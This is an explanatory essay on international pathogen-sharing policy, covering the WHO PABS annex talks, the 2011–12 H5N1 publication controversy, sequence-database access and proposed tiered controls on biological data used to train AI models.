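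*Pathogen Sharing* (2023), a note by the law firm Covington, presents a version of the industry's case. It covers comments that drew on a webinar sponsored by the international federation of pharmaceutical manufacturers. The note describes a patchwork of national laws on pathogens and a concern that demands for money or other concessions could make sharing slower than it was during COVID-19. It also presents a pandemic accord as a chance to clear up the confusion, so manufacturers have something to gain from common terms.

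Scientists differ on what conditions, if any, to attach to the pathogen sequences they share. In 2026, researchers in Switzerland released a hantavirus sequence with no restrictions, while researchers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo made Ebola sequences public but limited how others could use them. Alexandra Finch, of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, told an interviewer that a hybrid model best reflects these differences. She also wanted enforceable duties to share benefits, which the green option lacks.

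The fear of delay is well founded if lawyers have to negotiate during an outbreak, but much weaker if manufacturers sign a standard contract in advance, since they could then receive a new virus as quickly as they do now. The danger that users will go elsewhere is harder to answer. Indonesia had leverage in 2006 because manufacturers needed physical samples. Today a company may be able to start work from a sequence, and once an infected traveller reaches a country that publishes its data freely, the first country has little left to bargain with. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it, but a company in a hurry might ignore that distinction.

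Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, argues in *IGWG 7* (2026) that the duty to share products should begin when a company registers or sells them, not when it obtains a pathogen. Governments would require every manufacturer to show a binding agreement with WHO before selling pandemic products in their markets. The source of the virus would no longer matter, and researchers could use data freely. But lower-income countries would give up the bargaining power they get from controlling access to pathogens, and would rely on governments with large markets to enforce the rule against their own companies. If those governments did enforce it, this would probably be a better design than tying the duty to obtaining a pathogen.

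### The United States and its separate deals

The United States would be outside any such arrangement for now. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from WHO and stop negotiating the agreement. That May the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the World Health Assembly that the agreement would lock in the failings of WHO's pandemic response and that the United States would not take part.

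By late April 2026, the United States had signed nearly three dozen health agreements with individual countries. According to Health Policy Watch, these would require the countries to share pathogen samples and data with the US government in return for health aid. The agreements also exchange pathogens for benefits, but the benefit is aid to one country rather than a common supply of vaccines. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute warns that such deals can weaken a multilateral system by creating ways around it. For example, an American manufacturer might get a virus through the US government without signing anything with WHO.

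### Where the talks stand

In May 2026, when the Assembly gave the negotiators another year, the draft annex contained almost no agreed text. Moon thought this understated their progress, because delegates had learned how laboratories and databases work and had begun to offer compromises. By mid-November, they had held nine formal rounds since July 2025 without reaching a deal.

The latest round of negotiations ran from 2 to 13 November. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian co-chair, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) on the Austrian news site News.at. Delegates discussed how to distribute benefits under binding rules and what laboratories and other partners should do. His new co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou of France, called the talks remarkably constructive. Chairs have an interest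 in sounding hopeful, and neither announced agreement on a model or a contract.

Amprou had also helped lead the talks on the main agreement. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she calls very long negotiations "quite risky" because the diplomats and health experts who know the subject move on. Long talks are also harder for small delegations. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls in the same article that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the earlier negotiations while an African country might send one or two, which is partly why the African states negotiated as a group. The negotiators plan more rounds in January, February and March 2027, leaving little time to agree on a text before the Assembly meets in May.

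## Where withholding findings and sharing pathogens conflict

The guidance on withholding and the rules on sharing conflict less often than they seem, because they mostly cover different things. WHO limits its framework to the risks of health-related research and says the framework does not address managing responses to disease outbreaks. PABS would cover pathogens and their sequence data, but not what researchers learn from them. A government could ship a virus under PABS while a journal cut findings from a paper about the same virus, and both would be following the texts that apply to them.

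The boundary isn't always clear, though. WHO's list of sources of risk includes collecting samples during outbreaks and the public health laboratories that process them, so a laboratory working during an outbreak still has to think about safety and security. An analysis of a virus may also begin as an answer to a health ministry's question and end up as a research paper.

### Three cases near the boundary

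Suppose a national laboratory sequences a virus that is already making people ill. This is mainly outbreak response, so the WHO framework offers little guidance on it. The binding International Health Regulations of 2005 require states to give WHO public health information about events that could become international emergencies. Once PABS is running, the response would probably follow four steps on which Ramakrishnan saw convergence in September 2026: the laboratory would identify the pathogen and assess the risk, the government would notify WHO, designated bodies would make the sample and sequence available, and both the sample and the sequence would carry a permanent identifier. Negotiators haven't agreed to make these steps a legal duty. Still, everything here favours sharing, because hiding the sequence of a virus that is already spreading would do little to prevent misuse and would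 delay tests and vaccines.

A harder case is a finding about which natural variants of a virus are more dangerous. Surveillance laboratories need this information to recognise a worrying sample, but it could also help someone make the virus worse. The WHO framework's presumption in favour of publishing applies here, and Article 9 of the Pandemic Agreement might add some pressure to publish. Finishing the PABS annex would not remove this conflict. The best answer might be to share the finding only with surveillance laboratories, but restricted sharing proved very difficult in the H5N1 dispute.

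The two sets of rules overlap most when a laboratory alters a strain using a sample that another country shared. Under the WHO framework, the laboratory should seek review before and during the work, while the sharing rules determine what it owes the supplier. For influenza, the sharing rules are set out in the PIP Framework's contracts. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on pathogens, points out that the PIP Framework's definition of materials excludes sequence data, so a laboratory that worked only from a sequence might owe nothing under the contracts.

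For other pathogens, the answer depends on the annex. The draft definition quoted by Ramakrishnan includes disputed wording that would cover variants of known pathogens, "including mutations", and it doesn't require variants to have arisen in nature. A country might therefore have to offer other laboratories a strain made in one of its own, although a security adviser would want it kept there. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring countries only to notify WHO of such strains, not to share them.

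Negotiators seem to have paid little attention to questions like this. Under Article 12, PABS should be consistent with existing laws and standards on biosafety, biosecurity and the export of pathogens, which leaves such questions mostly to those other rules. Public accounts of the 2026 rounds concentrate on benefits, contracts, deadlines and the list of pathogens, and cover dual-use risk only briefly.

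### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, two teams submitted papers about H5N1 bird flu viruses that they had made more transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

The US government asked the NSABB, the advisory board that had backed publication of the 1918 influenza paper, to review the H5N1 papers. In December 2011 the board advised the teams to publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members were unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The US health department agreed and made a non-binding request to the teams and journals. The government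 also promised secure access to the missing details for people with a legitimate need. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the main official statements.

The researchers paused this line of work in January 2012, and WHO invited 22 people to meet in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The group included both research teams, journal representatives and people from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security.

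According to WHO's report of the meeting, participants thought the findings could help surveillance laboratories notice important changes in natural viruses and detect a potentially pandemic strain early, and might also help with vaccines. They doubted that redacting the papers would achieve much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Given the urgency of the public health need, they concluded that redacting them was "not viable". From a public health perspective, they preferred full disclosure after a public explanation of the work and a review of its safety and security.

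Hurlbut's *A science that knows no country* describes a unanimous vote for full publication, which appears to be wrong. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reported at the time that the NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the research, did not support full publication. The WHO group was also an odd choice to judge the papers, since it included their authors and editors. The international lawyer David Fidler, in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, noted that the group did not reflect the full range of views. He also found it hard to see why, if the need was urgent, the group had agreed to delay publication for an unspecified time.

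The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, including a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, and thought they would be more directly useful for surveillance. They also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would cooperate less. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately. They expected less benefit from it, partly because surveillance was too weak to catch such a virus before it spread.

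Both papers appeared in full in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. This doesn't prove that full publication was safe, because the board approved only revised versions, and a third of the voting members still objected to one of them.

Fidler thought the US government had no way to stop publication. The Dutch government had more power to do so, because it required Fouchier to get an export licence for his paper. Fouchier protested that the work was basic research and threatened to publish without a licence, but he eventually applied for one and received it. A refusal might have come too late anyway, because *Science* already had the manuscript on its servers in the United States, as Hurlbut points out.

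### Why nobody could build selective access

To share the full papers only with people who needed them, the Geneva group would have had to decide who qualified, which organisation would judge requests, how to send the material securely and how to keep it confidential afterwards. The readers would have been in many countries with different laws. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, thought that a restricted paper could not be kept restricted once it was sent to even ten academics. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert quoted in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, said many flu researchers had already seen the papers by then.

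These objections are weaker against a system set up before the research begins, with approved readers and an agreed host, than against one improvised in a few weeks for papers already circulating. The Geneva group accepted that such a mechanism might be needed in future. The NSABB voted for publication but also urged the US government to build one quickly.

US policy then put more weight on earlier review. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes rules NIH issued in February 2013 that required certain H5N1 proposals to be approved above the level of the funding agency before they could be funded. But early review couldn't help a surveillance laboratory that needed a sensitive result from an already approved project.

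### What researchers owe the countries that supplied the virus

The H5N1 dispute began months after WHO's members adopted the PIP Framework. On 30 December 2011, WHO stressed that laboratories receiving viruses through its network now had to collaborate with scientists in the countries of origin and acknowledge them. These terms didn't bind the two teams because they had obtained their samples earlier. WHO still warned that the research "must not undermine" the framework, and the Geneva group later agreed that future projects should involve the countries that supply the source material.

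Hurlbut compares the proposed redaction with Indonesia's earlier refusal to share samples. Critics had called Indonesia's conduct morally reprehensible, and now the United States and the Netherlands were considering limits on information that researchers had obtained using Indonesian viruses. The comparison is imperfect, because Indonesia wanted better terms while the NSABB feared an attack. But a supplying country might reasonably care less about why findings were withheld than about being unable to read what others had learned from its virus. Hurlbut also treats WHO's December statement as a warning about redaction, although the statement was about collaboration and credit and did not mention the proposed cuts.

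In January 2012 Fidler had raised a related question in *Risky Research and Human Health*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law. He asked whether researchers who must share the benefits of a virus must also share findings that seem too risky to publish. Giving the findings to every government that supplied the virus would make them harder to keep secret. Counting only vaccines and other products as benefits would keep the findings secret, but a supplying government would have to trust foreign experts about a danger that might affect its own population. Fidler found few binding international rules on lawful but dangerous research, and none that settled this question.

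Doing the research in the supplying country would help. In an invented case in WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), a Dr Naqvi refuses to ship influenza samples because of the risks in transit and invites a foreign colleague to use her laboratory instead. He sends a junior researcher, who develops a new method there and submits a paper that a journal editor fears someone could misuse. Naqvi's team would probably know the result even if the journal didn't publish it. But the editor would still have to decide whether to publish, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal to ship samples is about safety.

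### Open databases and registered users

There is a similar dispute about access to databases of pathogen sequences. Some, such as the American GenBank, let anyone download data anonymously. Others, such as GISAID, which began with influenza, require users to register and accept conditions, including crediting the laboratories that supplied the data. These conditions matter to scientists in lower-income countries who fear that better-equipped laboratories will publish results from their sequences first.

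Registration would help WHO trace benefits, because WHO can't hold a company to a contract without knowing the company used the data. The permanent identifiers planned for PABS would show where a sequence came from, but not who downloaded it. Registration could also help with security by leaving a record of unusual downloads.

Benefit-sharing and security need different checks. To collect benefits, WHO mainly has to know which company is using the data and whether it has signed an agreement. A security check has to verify the user's identity and confirm that they have a legitimate reason for access. Asking only for a name and an email address would add very little security, while fully vetting every user would be excessive for most sequences.

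Simple registration need not slow anyone down much, but discretionary approval can. NIH committees that screen requests for human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Depending on one database's operator is also risky. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* describes an interruption in the data behind Nextstrain, a public service that tracks how viruses evolve, and warns that a similar interruption early in a pandemic would be devastating.

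PABS could reduce both problems by giving every registered user automatic access to ordinary sequences and letting several databases hold copies. This would satisfy neither supporters of anonymous access nor the Africa Group, which wants countries to control downloads. In September the negotiators asked WHO's staff for a discussion paper on how to recognise databases.

### Proposals to limit data for biological AI

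Some researchers now want security controls on data as well as papers. AI models trained on biological data can help design medicines, but might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five tiers of restriction. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest tier, which has no limits. New sequences from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms would generally require managed access, with logs of who used them. Data that link viruses to dangerous traits would need stricter controls, including approval of each use and, in the highest tier, screening of users in advance.

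In the upper tiers, scientists would often work in a secure computing environment, where they would run their own software on the data and take away only results that had passed a check. The Africa Group's federated model has a similar design, so one system could in principle serve both purposes. But the Africa Group wants the supplying country to control access, while Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent US board to write the rules, local committees to apply them, and a right of appeal.

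Some evidence suggests that such limits would matter. Two models did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left virus data out of the training. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their tiers are preliminary and would need revision if models could learn dangerous traits from sequences alone. The proposal covers only newly created data and would work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

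Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but that may overstate their agreement. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes them as endorsing a broader appeal to prevent harmful uses of AI, so they may disagree about the tiers.

For public health, the most important exemption is for outbreaks. Policymakers would lift the limits on data about any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. That would include the sequence of a virus already spreading widely, but the first few cases might not count as significant, and a fast test is most valuable in those early days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who praises the proposal, raises this question about the start of the COVID-19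 pandemic.

The exemption is less useful for surveillance between outbreaks. A virus found in wild animals might fall under PABS because of its pandemic potential, while the AI proposal would restrict its sequence because nobody was ill yet. Findings about which natural variants are more dangerous would be a bigger problem because the data behind them could fall into the upper tiers. Giving recognised public health laboratories in every country an automatic right of access before any outbreak would address much of this.

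### Who decides, who may read and who pays

In *The fight over flu* (2012), a letter to *Nature*, the Rotterdam team objected to the way the United States was dominating the debate. They asked why the research community was following one country's advice when people had caught H5N1 in Asia and the Middle East, and whether the NSABB would also choose which foreign scientists and officials could see the full papers. They did not dispute the board's recommendation itself. The team had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the question was a good one. A meeting organised by the Johns Hopkins Berman Institute of Bioethics had agreed on the principle that developing and developed countries alike should have access to the best available data for influenza planning, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers weigh in on ethics of H5N1 research* (2012).

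Selective access could easily violate that principle unintentionally. A committee might clear people at well-known institutions because it could check their credentials quickly, and leave out a provincial laboratory that was more likely to encounter the virus first. Relying on existing security clearances would make this worse, because governments mostly give them to their own citizens.

Review also costs money. WHO acknowledges that many countries and scientific institutions have no structures for managing biological risks. If journals required a dual-use assessment with every relevant paper, a rich university could send the form to an existing committee, while a small laboratory might have to find outside experts or give up on submitting. Secure computing would cost even more. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees helping to cover its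 running costs, but they don't propose a similar fund for laboratories in poorer countries.

The main reply to the equity objection is that misuse or an accident would also harm lower-income countries, and might harm them more, given how long many of them waited for COVID-19 vaccines. In Scenario 7 of its framework, WHO considers risky work that moves to a country with few rules. The host country might gain jobs and training, but its people would be nearest the laboratory if something went wrong. A blanket exemption from review for lower-income countries would therefore be a bad way to make the system fair.

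This reply is a good argument for restraint, but not for letting a few rich countries decide when to exercise it. If everyone bears the risk, lower-income countries have a claim to help judge it and to receive funding for the reviews others expect of them. WHO's framework includes a commitment to involve scientists from lower-income countries, but consulting them on general guidance is easier than including them when an editor has a few weeks to decide on a paper. A standing panel with members from several regions, which journals could consult in confidence, would make it possible to include them in these decisions. Governments would first have to agree who appoints the members and who may show them the full paper.
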